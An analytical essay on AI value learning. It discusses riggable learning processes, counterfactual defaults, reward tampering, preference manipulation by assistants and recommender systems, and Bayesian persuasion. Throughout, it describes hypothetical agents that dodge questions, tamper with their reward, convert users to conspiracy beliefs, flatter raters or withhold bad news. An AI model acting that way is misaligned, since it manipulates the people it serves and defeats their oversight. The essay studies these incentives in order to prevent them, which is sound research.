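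The process is unriggable because the agent has a 50% chance of ending up wanting white to win, whether or not it reverses its goal. But losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent reverses its goal and then loses deliberately. The reversal swaps the effects of the two coin results, which leaves their average unchanged.

An agent can also avoid consulting anyone. Suppose a household robot thinks its owner is equally likely to ask it to tidy or to cook. It could wait for her decision, or toss a coin now and do whichever job comes up. Tossing the coin doesn't favour either job, so the process remains unriggable, but the owner no longer has any say.

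Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the list of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable equivalent with the same expected reward function after every history. The two processes therefore give the agent the same reasons to act, so designers can check the algebraic condition instead if they find it easier. But uninfluenceability does not rule out bad behaviour. The chess player's process also has an uninfluenceable equivalent, and the agent throws the game under that one too.

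The equivalent process gets its result by counting different things as facts. For the chess player, the enlarged list can include environments where the coin would land one way if the agent reversed its goal and the other way if it didn't. Reversing the goal then amounts to learning one of these results instead of the other. So whether the agent is manipulating its goal or discovering it depends partly on which environments the designer lists.

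The equivalent process may also need reward functions that nobody had in mind. For the child who thinks all four environments equally likely, one such process assigns 1½*R*_B − ½*R*_D to the environment where both parents would say "banker", and ½*R*_B + ½*R*_D to the one where only the mother would. If the mother says "banker", these two environments are equally likely, so the average is *R*_B, as required. But the first function, taken literally, rewards the child for being a bad doctor, which neither parent recommended.

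### What the envelope would have contained

To prevent an agent from manipulating its learning, Armstrong and colleagues suggest defining its goal by what would have happened under a policy fixed in advance. In their example, a designer tells an agent to maximise whatever reward function is written in an envelope. If the instruction refers to what someone wrote an hour ago, the learning process is uninfluenceable, because the agent can only find out what was written. If it refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write the message itself.

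The designer could instead ask for the reward function that the envelope would have contained an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it has no reason to, because that message isn't evidence of what someone would have written if the agent had stayed off.

Any learning process can be repaired in this way. The designer picks a default policy *π* and defines the probability of each reward function in each environment as

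$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

This is the probability that the original process would have selected *R* if the agent had followed *π* in environment *μ*. The agent can now depart from *π*, but its goal is still what it would have been under *π*. If the child's default is to ask the mother, the right career is the one the mother would have named, and the father's answer matters only as evidence of what she would have said.

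A designer could also make a process unriggable with algebra alone, adding a correction to the reward function after each action so that every action has the same expected result. Suppose the default action always selects *R*, and another selects *R* or *R*′ by a fair coin flip. The correction changes the coin flip's two results to 1½*R* − ½*R*′ and ½*R* + ½*R*′, which average to *R*. If *R* stands for an elderly man's safety and *R*′ for his independence, the first result rewards the agent for taking away his independence. The counterfactual method avoids this because it only mixes the original reward functions.

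*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) applies the counterfactual method to an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function mistakenly favours rocks until the agent visits the user, who corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on squares that change its reward function directly. An ordinary agent sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects them all. The counterfactual agent's default is to go to the user and stay there. Once it knows how the user makes corrections, it can predict that under this default the user would have told it to collect diamonds, so it collects them.

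### Asking and not asking in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested the counterfactual method in a four-by-three grid. The father stands one square west of the agent's starting position, and the mother two squares east. A pile of money lies one square to the north and a stethoscope one square to the south. The banker's reward function gives 10 for the money, the doctor's gives 1 for the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for every move. The first parent the agent visits determines its career. If it visits neither, it gives the two reward functions equal weight.

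Armstrong and colleagues compared a standard agent with a counterfactual one whose default policy is to walk straight to the mother. Both learned by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which an agent keeps revising its estimate of the reward each action leads to. They ran Q-learning 1,000 times for each setup. The table gives the value of the best policies, and its last two columns score the agents by what the mother would say.

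| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Reward by its own reckoning | Reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Visits nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Visits the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
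| The parents agree, but on either career | Visits the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but her answer doesn't count until the agent hears it. So it takes five moves to visit the mother and then get the money, while the counterfactual agent gets the money in one move. This is another sacrifice, because going straight north is better by both reward functions.

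In the second case, the agent knows that either parent would tell it to become a doctor, so it avoids them both. Until it asks, half its weight is still on the banker's function, and the money is worth ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. If it visited the father and then fetched the stethoscope, it would get only 0.7.

In the third case, the agent asks the father because he is nearer. When the parents agree, which happens half the time, it gets 9.7 or 0.7 with equal probability. When they disagree, it collects the wrong object and gets −0.3. Its average is ¼ × 9.7 + ¼ × 0.7 − ½ × 0.3 = 2.45. The counterfactual agent takes the longer walk to the mother and averages 5.0.

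Anyone could work out these rewards by counting squares, so the runs mainly confirm that an ordinary learning algorithm can find the policies without being programmed to dodge questions. They don't show how often a large system that learns differently would do the same.

The comparison also relies on treating the mother's answer as correct, a choice Armstrong and colleagues make openly. The rule the child started with gave both parents equal authority. Her answer counts as correct only because the default policy goes to her. If the default went to the father, the standard agent in the third case would be doing exactly what the counterfactual agent did, and both would get 5.2. An agent that walked to the mother and obeyed her would average only 2.25, judged by the father's answer. In the first case, changing the default would make the counterfactual agent become a doctor instead of a banker.

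### Choosing a default for the woman and her father

The woman deciding about her elderly father is in a similar position to the child, except that someone else chooses the order in which she hears the testimonies. Suppose an AI assistant will play her the two testimonies and then carry out whatever she prefers. As before, she moves her father if she hears first from the man who flourished at home, and keeps him at home if she hears first from the daughter. The assistant scores 10 for completing a move but only 1 for arranging good care at home, which is difficult. It then has the same reason to play the man's testimony first as the child had to ask the mother.

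With the counterfactual method, the assistant's goal is to satisfy the preference she would have had if a default policy had informed her. If the default plays the man's testimony first, the goal is to move her father, even if the assistant actually plays the testimonies in the other order. The assistant therefore no longer has a reason to steer her, which is a real improvement. But if a second designer's default plays the daughter's testimony first, the second assistant's goal is to keep her father at home. Both processes are uninfluenceable, meaning that neither assistant can alter its goal, but each goal still depends on the order of testimonies, which the designer now chooses instead of the assistant.

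Sometimes it makes no difference which default they choose. If Ben's assistant can tell him by any honest route that the can contains anchovies, he will give the same answer under every default that informs him. In such cases, the default doesn't affect the answer, but it can stop an assistant from avoiding the question, as the agent did when it knew both parents would say "doctor". The choice matters when honest routes lead to different answers, which is also when an assistant has the most to gain by choosing the route itself.

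It may still be better for a person to choose the route than for the assistant to. A designer who fixes one default for thousands of families can't tailor it to this woman, and other people can read it and object before anyone uses it. But a designer who works for a chain of care homes may know which order fills more rooms. Publishing the default makes it easier to notice if the designer chose that order, though critics would have to know how families respond to each one.

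The assistant's absence is perhaps the most obvious neutral default, as in the envelope example. Everitt and colleagues similarly want a default that influences the user's corrections as little as possible, because it may then show what an unmanipulated user would want. This works well if the user already knows that she wants diamonds, but less well for informed preferences, since an assistant that has no influence on the woman hasn't informed her either. Without the assistant, her preference would reflect whatever she had happened to hear. A default where she learns more brings her closer to full information, but it also gives the designer more information to select and arrange.

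A designer could avoid favouring either order by having the default choose between them at random, with equal probability. The woman's target is then an even mixture of the two reward functions, and further evidence will not narrow it to one of them. An assistant that maximises expected reward compares ½ × 10 for moving her father with ½ × 1 for keeping him at home, and moves him. The agent that asked nobody took the money for the same reason. Randomising removes the bias towards one order, but the decision now depends on how the designer scaled the two reward functions relative to each other, which is a judgement about how much each outcome matters.

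The most appealing default is probably to let her lead. A policy can respond to what has happened so far, so the designer could have the assistant answer her questions in the order she asks them and stop when she says she has heard enough. This gives her much of the control that Christiano's simulated person had. The designer still has to choose the wording of the answers and what she sees before her first question, but these are smaller choices than the whole order of a briefing.

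### Predicting a conversation that never takes place

The assistant has to estimate what the woman would have said under the default. This is easy in the grid, where the mother gives the same answer whenever the agent arrives, but a person's answer may depend on the conversation so far. If the assistant plays the daughter's testimony first, the woman's reply is poor evidence of what she would have said after hearing the man first, and the assistant can't return her to her earlier state. Everitt and colleagues observe that an agent can learn to make such estimates if the same stable causes affect both the actual and the imagined situation, though the calculations can take a lot of computation. The assistant could instead observe the answer by following the default, but it would have to do so in full with every user.

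Designers also have to specify the imagined situation. In a comment on Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015), Christiano warned that conditioning on extremely improbable events can lead to strange beliefs. An assistant may be almost certain that someone switched it on. If it has to suppose that no one did, it might find it more plausible that its senses are deceiving it than that it is off. Its estimate of what the woman would have said could then be bizarre.

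Even with an accurate estimate, the assistant can ignore what she now thinks. Everitt and colleagues point out that a counterfactual agent may disregard a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the default. For instance, the woman might learn from a neighbour that the care home has failed an inspection, and tell the assistant she has changed her mind. If she wouldn't have met the neighbour under the default, the assistant disregards her new opinion. The designer could write a default that passes on inspection reports, but can't anticipate every fact that might matter to her.

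Everitt and colleagues also note that an agent with this kind of process may still have a motive to get information by unacceptable means, such as forcibly interrogating the user. The assistant can't change what the woman would have said, but it may benefit from knowing it sooner.

They suggest combining the method with a second one, in which the agent always uses its current learning process and plans as if nobody will ever replace that process. Such an agent has no reason to resist or cause a replacement. If the default turned out badly, the user could tell the assistant to follow her present instructions instead. This safeguard would be valuable, but she would have to notice that something was wrong, and what she noticed would depend partly on what the assistant had told her.

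### Limits of the guarantee

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Designers who want an unriggable process must therefore settle a great deal before it starts, even though they turned to value learning because they couldn't write down what people value in advance. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and change, though they don't propose one.

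Some researchers doubt that rigging would arise in a well-designed assistance game, in which a machine starts out unsure what a person wants. If the machine has fixed initial probabilities for the person's possible goals and updates them correctly, it can't expect to shift them in a favourable direction. This is true if the probabilities concern something the machine can't control. But a machine can have initial probabilities and a rule for updating them without meeting that condition. For example, a machine that starts with even odds on whether people prefer cake or death, and then believes whatever its programmer says, can rig the result if it can influence what the programmer says.

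A more serious criticism is that an uninfluenceable process protects the choice of goal but not the person affected by how the agent pursues it. Suppose a process always selects a reward function that counts how often the user smiles. Nothing the agent does can change that function, so the process is uninfluenceable, but the agent has a strong reason to drug the user. Similarly, if the woman preferred, under the default, to feel at peace with her decision, the assistant could satisfy that preference by keeping bad news about her father from her. The definition also treats the person's answers as fixed responses to the agent's actions, and gives no guidance on which answers to trust if her preferences change while the agent is in use.

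Finally, the designer has to define what the default does. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process based on asking a parent needs definitions of "asking" and "parent", which they leave to other research. Similarly, a default that informs the woman of her father's risk of a fall needs a definition of "informing", and Velleman's objection about presentation implies that this definition must require more than accuracy.

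## An assistant that can change its user

An assistant whose goal nobody can alter may still pursue that goal by changing the person it serves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and four colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, models such changes. Its opening example is Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and help her order fast food. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. Alice would then end up sincerely satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her when she made the first request.

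### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process. This consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and one reward function that scores every step. Carroll and colleagues define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which also keeps track of the person:

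$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

Here *S* is the set of states of the outside world and *A* is the set of actions. Θ is the set of the person's possible cognitive states, and each cognitive state *θ* has its own reward function *R*_θ. The rule *T* gives the probabilities of the next world state and the next cognitive state together, so one action can change both. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person judges the AI's actions, including beliefs and moods, because current methods of learning rewards from feedback can't reliably separate these from preferences.

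A person in one cognitive state can have opinions about what should happen when they are in another. To judge a policy *π* by *θ*, one therefore lets *R*_θ score every step, whatever state the person is in at the time, and takes the expected total:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_H\right]$$

Here *r*_k is the score that *R*_θ gives to step *k* when the AI follows *π*, and the horizon *H* is the number of steps the AI plans for. A policy is optimal with respect to *θ* if no other policy has a higher total. The process is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach.

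Bob's case is ambiguous in this sense. At each step, an AI system can either show him conspiracy theories, which makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him in his original state or returns him to it. The original Bob never wants to see them, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob always wants to see them, even if he were to stop being one.

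| | System does nothing | System shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob's score | +10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob's score | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system maximises Bob's satisfaction as he goes, scoring each step by the Bob who exists at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, and it is roughly what a recommender system maximises when developers train it to collect clicks over a long period. Doing nothing for *H* steps earns 10*H*. If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories at every step, the original Bob scores the first step and the converted Bob scores the remaining *H* − 1:

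$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200$$

Converting Bob earns more than the 10*H* from leaving him alone whenever *H* exceeds about 2.2. With a horizon of two steps, converting him earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. With three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and with ten they are 800 and 100.

The original Bob has little influence on the total because he scores only one step. If he really minded, he could give a much lower score than −100, and a lower one still if the system was going to run for years. But the converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding their scores also assumes that a point means the same to both of them.

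Because of that assumption, real-time reward can favour something that every version of the person opposes. In another of the paper's examples, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in their original state, and at 25 and 20 once influenced. They prefer inaction by 5 points in both states. Over ten steps, leaving them alone earns 50. Influencing them for nine steps and leaving them alone on the tenth earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, because they score both options higher once influenced.

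### Locking in the first answer

An obvious fix is to score every step by the preferences Bob had at the start. Carroll and colleagues call this initial reward. If the process starts with the original Bob, doing nothing earns 10*H* and showing him conspiracy theories earns −100*H*, so the system leaves him alone. A designer gets something like this by learning a person's reward function once and then training an AI to maximise it over long conversations.

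But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it earns 100*H* for showing him more conspiracy theories and −100*H* for stopping, so it keeps him as he is. If he happens to lose his beliefs, the system shows him more conspiracy theories to bring him back, although he no longer wants them. This problem, called reward lock-in, may persist even if the system relearns his preferences every few months, because if Bob is still a conspiracy theorist, he will probably ask for the same thing.

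The paper also illustrates lock-in with a kitchen from the video game *Overcooked*, where a robot helps a human player who enjoys some jobs more than others. Each onion the player puts in a pot moves their weight on onions halfway to 1, and each plate they deliver moves it halfway to 0. This is the same rule by which the two testimonies moved the woman's weight on her father's independence. Suppose the player starts out caring only about plates. Every dish needs three onions but only one plate, so a robot maximising real-time reward blocks the plates until the player gives up and learns to like onions. A robot maximising initial reward may instead keep the player away from onions, even when adding one would raise the team's score, because a single onion would raise the player's weight on onions from 0 to a half, and they might then want to do a different job.

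An assistant that maximises initial reward can also lead people to abandon the preferences it is using. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. He is doing nothing about it, but his assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and scores every further step at −10. An assistant that maximises initial reward gets him writing and never lets him stop, however miserable he is, because it uses his original preferences, which rate a poet's life highly.

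### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

A programmer who treats Bob's mind as one more part of the world, with a single reward function for everything, still has to choose between the two Bobs. The function must score the step at which the original Bob sees his first conspiracy theory. If it uses the score he would give at the time, it is the same as real-time reward, and any other score is also a choice about whose opinion counts.

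Carroll and colleagues compare eight such choices. The table shows what an assistant would do under each one with Bob, starting from his original state, and with Derek, starting from his unfulfilled ambition.

| Notion of alignment | Whose preferences score the steps | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converts him, if the horizon exceeds two steps | Leaves him alone |
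| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, if the AI doesn't alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
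| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Privileged reward | One self chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Final reward gives an assistant the most freedom to manipulate. Converting Bob is rewarded even with a horizon of one step, because the converted Bob then scores that step at +100. With Derek, the assistant keeps him writing and lets go at the very end, so that he has his ambition again when he looks back. The usual argument for final reward, that people judge better in hindsight, does not account for the assistant's influence on that hindsight. Training chatbots on human feedback resembles final reward, since raters judge an answer after reading it, and some chatbots have learned to flatter them.

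Natural-shifts reward avoids locking people into their first opinions, because it lets their preferences develop as they would have without the AI. It amounts to the counterfactual method from the parents example, with the assistant's absence as the default. But if a person would have developed bad habits on their own, the assistant serves those habits. Derek still becomes a miserable poet, because he would have kept wanting to be one without the assistant.

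Constrained real-time reward adds a rule that the AI may not change how the person's cognitive states develop. This prevents it from converting Bob, but would also rule out most teaching and therapy, and in nearly all of the paper's examples the AI can only do nothing. Myopic reward is less strict. It lets the AI influence people but has it plan only one step ahead, so the AI leaves the original Bob alone but keeps Bob converted if he already has been.

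ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability, is the paper's own proposal. A policy *π* qualifies only if every reachable self thinks it at least as good as having the AI do nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

*EU*_θ is again the expected total by *θ*'s scores, and *π*_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that qualify, the AI chooses one that it can't improve for any self without making it worse for another. Each of Bob's selves can veto a policy, so the AI does nothing to him.

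*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, objects that such a rule would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. This seems right when a person's selves disagree sharply, but not when they agree that inaction is worst. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI could talk Taylor into either career, and the undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher would all say afterwards that staying undecided was worst. ParetoUD therefore permits both careers and rules out doing nothing. It breaks the tie between the careers arbitrarily, so the AI still chooses Taylor's career, even though all of Taylor's selves benefit.

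### Privileging the informed self

Privileged reward scores every step by the preferences of one self, *θ*\*, whether or not the person will ever be that self. Carroll and colleagues put coherent extrapolated volition in this category, along with attempts to correct people's feedback for cognitive biases. The full-information proposal also fits, with *θ*\* as the fully informed self. Carroll and colleagues don't object to the method if the chosen self leads to good behaviour. A designer could privilege Bob's original self, and the system would leave him alone, but that designer would already know the right answer.

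To use a person's informed self, a designer has to find out what it would want. One way is to infer this from the flawed answers people actually give. That requires an accurate account of every way those answers go wrong, and Armstrong's result about irrational choosers implies that behaviour alone can't supply it. The other way is to bring someone into the ideal state and ask them. The philosopher Roderick Firth, who described such an ideal observer in 1952, thought the observer would have to be omniscient and able to perceive everything. Nobody can reach that state, so in practice what designers call the informed self will be a model's guess or a person who has learned somewhat more than before.

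After hearing both testimonies, the woman deciding about her elderly father gives his independence a weight of 0.375 or 0.625, depending on which she heard first. In the model these are two different cognitive states, although she has the same information in both. A designer who decides to use the informed woman's preferences therefore still hasn't chosen a reward function. Averaging the two weights gives 0.5, the weight she started with.

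Even if the designer picks the right self, a system that serves this self has no built-in reason to make the actual person better informed. It scores outcomes by the informed self's preferences, whatever the actual person knows or believes at the time. Suppose the woman's informed self would move her father to the care home. Her assistant could explain the risks patiently, or frighten her with stories about falls until she signed the forms. If frightening her is quicker, it scores higher unless the informed self also objects to the method. The model makes this objection awkward to express, because its reward functions can score an action or a change in the world but can't directly score a change in the person. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest letting people's reward functions also score the move from one cognitive state to another.

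They also mention the more modest possibility of scoring each step as the person would if their beliefs were correct. An assistant would then gain nothing by deceiving someone, and Ben would get his tuna. This might also help Bob if he scores conspiracy theories at +100 because he thinks they are true, since he would score them much lower if his beliefs were correct. But if he has come to love the company of other believers and doesn't much care whether the theories are true, correcting his beliefs would barely change the score.

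### The same numbers with a personal trainer

Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same mathematics as Bob's. Diana is tired, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out, which makes her energetic, or leave her alone, which leaves her tired. When tired, she scores being left alone at +10 and a nudge at −100. When energetic, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at +100. She wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired, though she knows she won't like it then.

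Many people who would object to converting Bob are more comfortable with nudging Diana. But the two cases have the same number of cognitive states, the same scores, and actions with the same effects. A system that uses only this information will influence both people or neither. If Bob's original self and Diana's energetic self are the ones to listen to, the system will get one of the two cases wrong. The same numbers would also fit a piano teacher and a reluctant pupil who later loves the piano. So the structure of a decision process isn't enough to distinguish teaching from manipulation, even when it includes every score the person would give.

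The natural objection is that the description leaves too much out. Conspiracy theories are mostly false and exercise is mostly healthy, so a fuller description would distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on such omissions, but reply that designers can't expect to record everything relevant, and that reward-learning methods may well produce similar numbers for cases we feel very differently about. I also think someone has to decide which missing facts matter. Truth and health are good candidates, but a designer who adds them relies on a view about which influences are legitimate, and the formula was supposed to supply that view.

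The argument is also weaker if nudging Diana isn't clearly right. She may have good reasons for wanting to be left alone, and overriding them could be paternalistic. The paper rates leaving her alone as roughly acceptable and calls the policy of always nudging her hard to assess. Still, someone who would leave both people alone probably thinks converting Bob is much worse than pestering Diana, and the numbers don't reflect that difference.

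### Planning less far ahead

Converting Bob produces a net gain only from the third step, so a designer might give the system a horizon of two, which works in his case. Short horizons also help more generally. A system that plans two steps ahead can't discover a form of influence that takes ten, and it has less time to make up for any early loss from influencing the user.

The paper proves a general version of the second point for cases where the person can change only once and cannot change back. If the average reward per step after the change exceeds the best average without it, real-time reward will favour the change over a long enough horizon, because the reward lost in bringing it about is fixed while the gain grows with every step.

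But a system with a short horizon also misses long-term costs. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the site less later, so a system that looks only one step ahead chooses it. YouTube became interested in planning further ahead partly to avoid clickbait. However, a longer horizon might also let the system learn how to addict its users, which takes longer but may bring more reward.

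There may be no simple cut-off in the horizon either. In one constructed example, doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on into negative numbers. Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In another example, it is better for every odd horizon and worse for every even one.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. Suppose a video site recommends whichever video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and regularly retrains its predictions on what users then watch. Although it picks only one video at a time, each prediction includes the effects of later recommendations, and repeated retraining can in theory lead it to the same policy as a system that plans the whole session. In practice its predictions are imperfect and its users keep changing, so nobody knows how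 close real sites come to this.

### Ignoring influence and penalising it

Another approach keeps the long horizon and removes the system's incentive to change people. In 2022 Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed path-specific objectives. Showing Bob a video can raise his later scores along two paths. He may enjoy the video, or it may change what he enjoys. A path-specific objective counts only effects along the first path, for instance by scoring him as though his preferences had developed without the system. Every conspiracy theory then scores −100, however many he has already seen, so the system gains nothing by converting him.

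The assistant might still convert Bob by accident. A system that ignores its effects on Bob's preferences has no reason to cause or avoid them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt use the term "stability" for the condition under which such side effects stay harmless. Carroll and colleagues point out that the simulated recommender system in that work suggests many real settings aren't stable. They therefore count any policy that changes how a person's preferences develop as influence, whether or not the system gains from the change.

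Designers could instead penalise the system for side effects. Also in 2022, Carroll and three co-authors proposed estimating how a recommender system would shift its users' preferences and penalising those shifts. They tested the idea on simulated users, inferring each user's preferences from their history by assuming that people are more likely, but not certain, to choose what they prefer.

We can use Bob's numbers to calculate how large a penalty has to be. Suppose the system loses *λ* points for each step that begins with Bob as a conspiracy theorist. Converting him then earns 100*H* − 200 − *λ*(*H* − 1), while leaving him alone earns 10*H*. If *λ* is 80, converting him is worthwhile once the horizon passes 12 steps, but if *λ* is 90 or more, it never is. A penalty of 90 would therefore protect Bob at any horizon, but because Diana's numbers are the same, it would also stop her trainer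 from ever getting her off the sofa.

Both approaches need an estimate of how people would have changed without the system. To learn this from data, a designer has to observe many people and assume that people in the same cognitive state react alike. That assumption is doubtful for something as personal as the daughter's story about the kitchen floor. It is also unclear what doing nothing means for a recommender system, because an empty page is hardly a realistic alternative. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count serving ordinary news as doing nothing and admit this is somewhat arbitrary.

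### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, so designers should limit how they do it. They model preferences in layers, from passing wants through practical goals and personal identity to abstract values. They also separate the person's beliefs from their preferences, and the AI's actions from the interaction structure (how the system presents information, frames options and asks for answers). The AI would try to increase the person's estimated well-being over time, subject to five constraints.

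Inner coherence limits how much conflict the system may create between layers, as when someone takes on extra work to support their family and then never sees them. Reflective endorsement requires that the person, looking back at the end, wouldn't much prefer that things had gone differently. Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors behind the person's preferences don't grow on average. Empowerment tells the system to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want. The remaining constraint, bounded influence, compares the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy *π* with those under a baseline policy *π*₀:

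$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right) \leq B$$

Here *d* is the distance between two sets of preferences, *T* is the last step, and *B* is the limit on the system's total influence. A second limit, *δ*_max, applies to the distance at each step.

These constraints can distinguish Bob from Diana. Conspiracy theories make Bob's beliefs less accurate, which violates epistemic integrity, while a nudge to exercise needn't make Diana believe anything false. Bob's table of scores lacked this information because it didn't track beliefs separately. Reflective endorsement doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the converted Bob is delighted with the outcome, just as the altruist was glad to have become an egoist.

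The constraints help less with the woman and her father. Both testimonies are true, and she will endorse whichever decision she reaches by the values she then has. Suppose the baseline leaves her weight on independence at 0.5. Whether she hears the man or the daughter first, her weight is 0.25 from the baseline after one testimony and 0.125 after two. Any limits that permit one order therefore permit the other, and the assistant may choose between them. Empowerment might favour a trial month at the care home, which would be sensible, but she would still have to decide afterwards.

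Someone also has to set the standards. In this framework designers and institutions determine the interaction structure, and Kanwal and Tran leave open the size of each limit, the measure of distance and the choice of baseline. They suggest that the baseline could be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. A tutor may change a pupil's preferences far more than a newspaper changes a reader's, so a company that could describe its product as educational would be allowed to change its users more. Someone must also decide what counts as a factual error for the purposes of epistemic integrity. Kanwal and Tran restrict epistemic integrity to facts, exclude moral disagreement and advise caution where the evidence is poor.

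Kanwal and Tran also argue that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence, and that protecting someone's agency may then require changing what they want. This is plausible for addiction, and doctors already have ways to judge whether a patient can make their own decisions. But it also lets whoever sets the standards decide whose preferences need changing. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this, saying that their constraints aren't uniquely correct and that the framework is partly meant to let people examine such choices. Regulators could do some of this, but companies have less reason to, since their income may depend on the preferences their products create.

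The constraints are called "meta-preferences", which suggests that they are the person's own wishes about how to change, but the framework doesn't require the person to hold them. Users could perhaps set their own limits, much as Alice did when she asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. If the assistant keeps refusing after she has sincerely changed her mind, it locks in her initial preferences. But if she can lift the limit whenever she likes, an assistant that gains from her satisfaction has a reason to persuade her to lift it.

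## A prosecutor, a judge and an opposing advocate

The recommender system in Bob's case profited by changing what Bob wanted. Someone who provides information can also steer a person whose values never change, who reasons perfectly and who hears nothing false. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor trying to convince a judge that defendants are guilty.

The judge scores 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts whenever she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 both verdicts are equally good for her, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts.) The prosecutor scores 1 for every conviction, just or unjust. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witnesses, but the law requires him to report everything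 he finds. The judge knows which investigation he chose and why.

### How to convict 60% of defendants when 30% are guilty

If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone, because the probability of guilt is 0.3 and she needs at least 0.5 to convict. If his investigation removes all doubt, she convicts the guilty 30%. To get more convictions, he needs a test that sometimes incriminates the innocent.

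Let *y* be the probability that the test incriminates a guilty defendant, and *x* the probability that it incriminates an innocent one. By Bayes' rule, the judge's probability of guilt after an incriminating result is

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{incriminating}) = \frac{0.3y}{0.3y + 0.7x}$$

This is at least 0.5 as long as 0.7*x* is no greater than 0.3*y*. The test incriminates a defendant with probability 0.3*y* + 0.7*x*, which under that condition is at most 0.6*y*. So the prosecutor should set *y* to 1, which means that the test catches every guilty defendant. He should then make *x* as large as the condition allows, which is 3/7. The probability of conviction is

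$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 0.6$$

No test can give the prosecutor a higher chance of conviction. The judge's probabilities of guilt after the possible results must average 0.3, her probability before the investigation. She convicts only when her probability of guilt is at least 0.5, so if she convicts with probability *q*, that average is at least 0.5*q*. Therefore *q* can't exceed 0.6.

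For 100 typical defendants, the results are as follows.

| Investigation | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Total convicted | Just verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's best | 30 | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| Complete | 30 | 0 | 30 | 100 |

The judge gets 70 verdicts right with or without the prosecutor's investigation. Ignoring his evidence wouldn't protect her, because she would then free the 30 guilty defendants instead of convicting 30 innocent ones. *Annie, Are You Okay?* recommended that advising systems disclose whose objective they serve, but this judge already knows the prosecutor's objective, and he still gets his 60 convictions.

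The prosecutor benefits because the judge has to turn a probability into a yes or a no. An incriminating result raises her probability of guilt from 0.3 to exactly 0.5, which changes her verdict. An exonerating result lowers it to 0, which doesn't hurt him because she would have acquitted at 0.3 too. He could get fewer convictions from a stricter judge. If she convicted only at 0.9 or above, by the same argument he could get at most 0.3/0.9, or about 33%, of defendants convicted.

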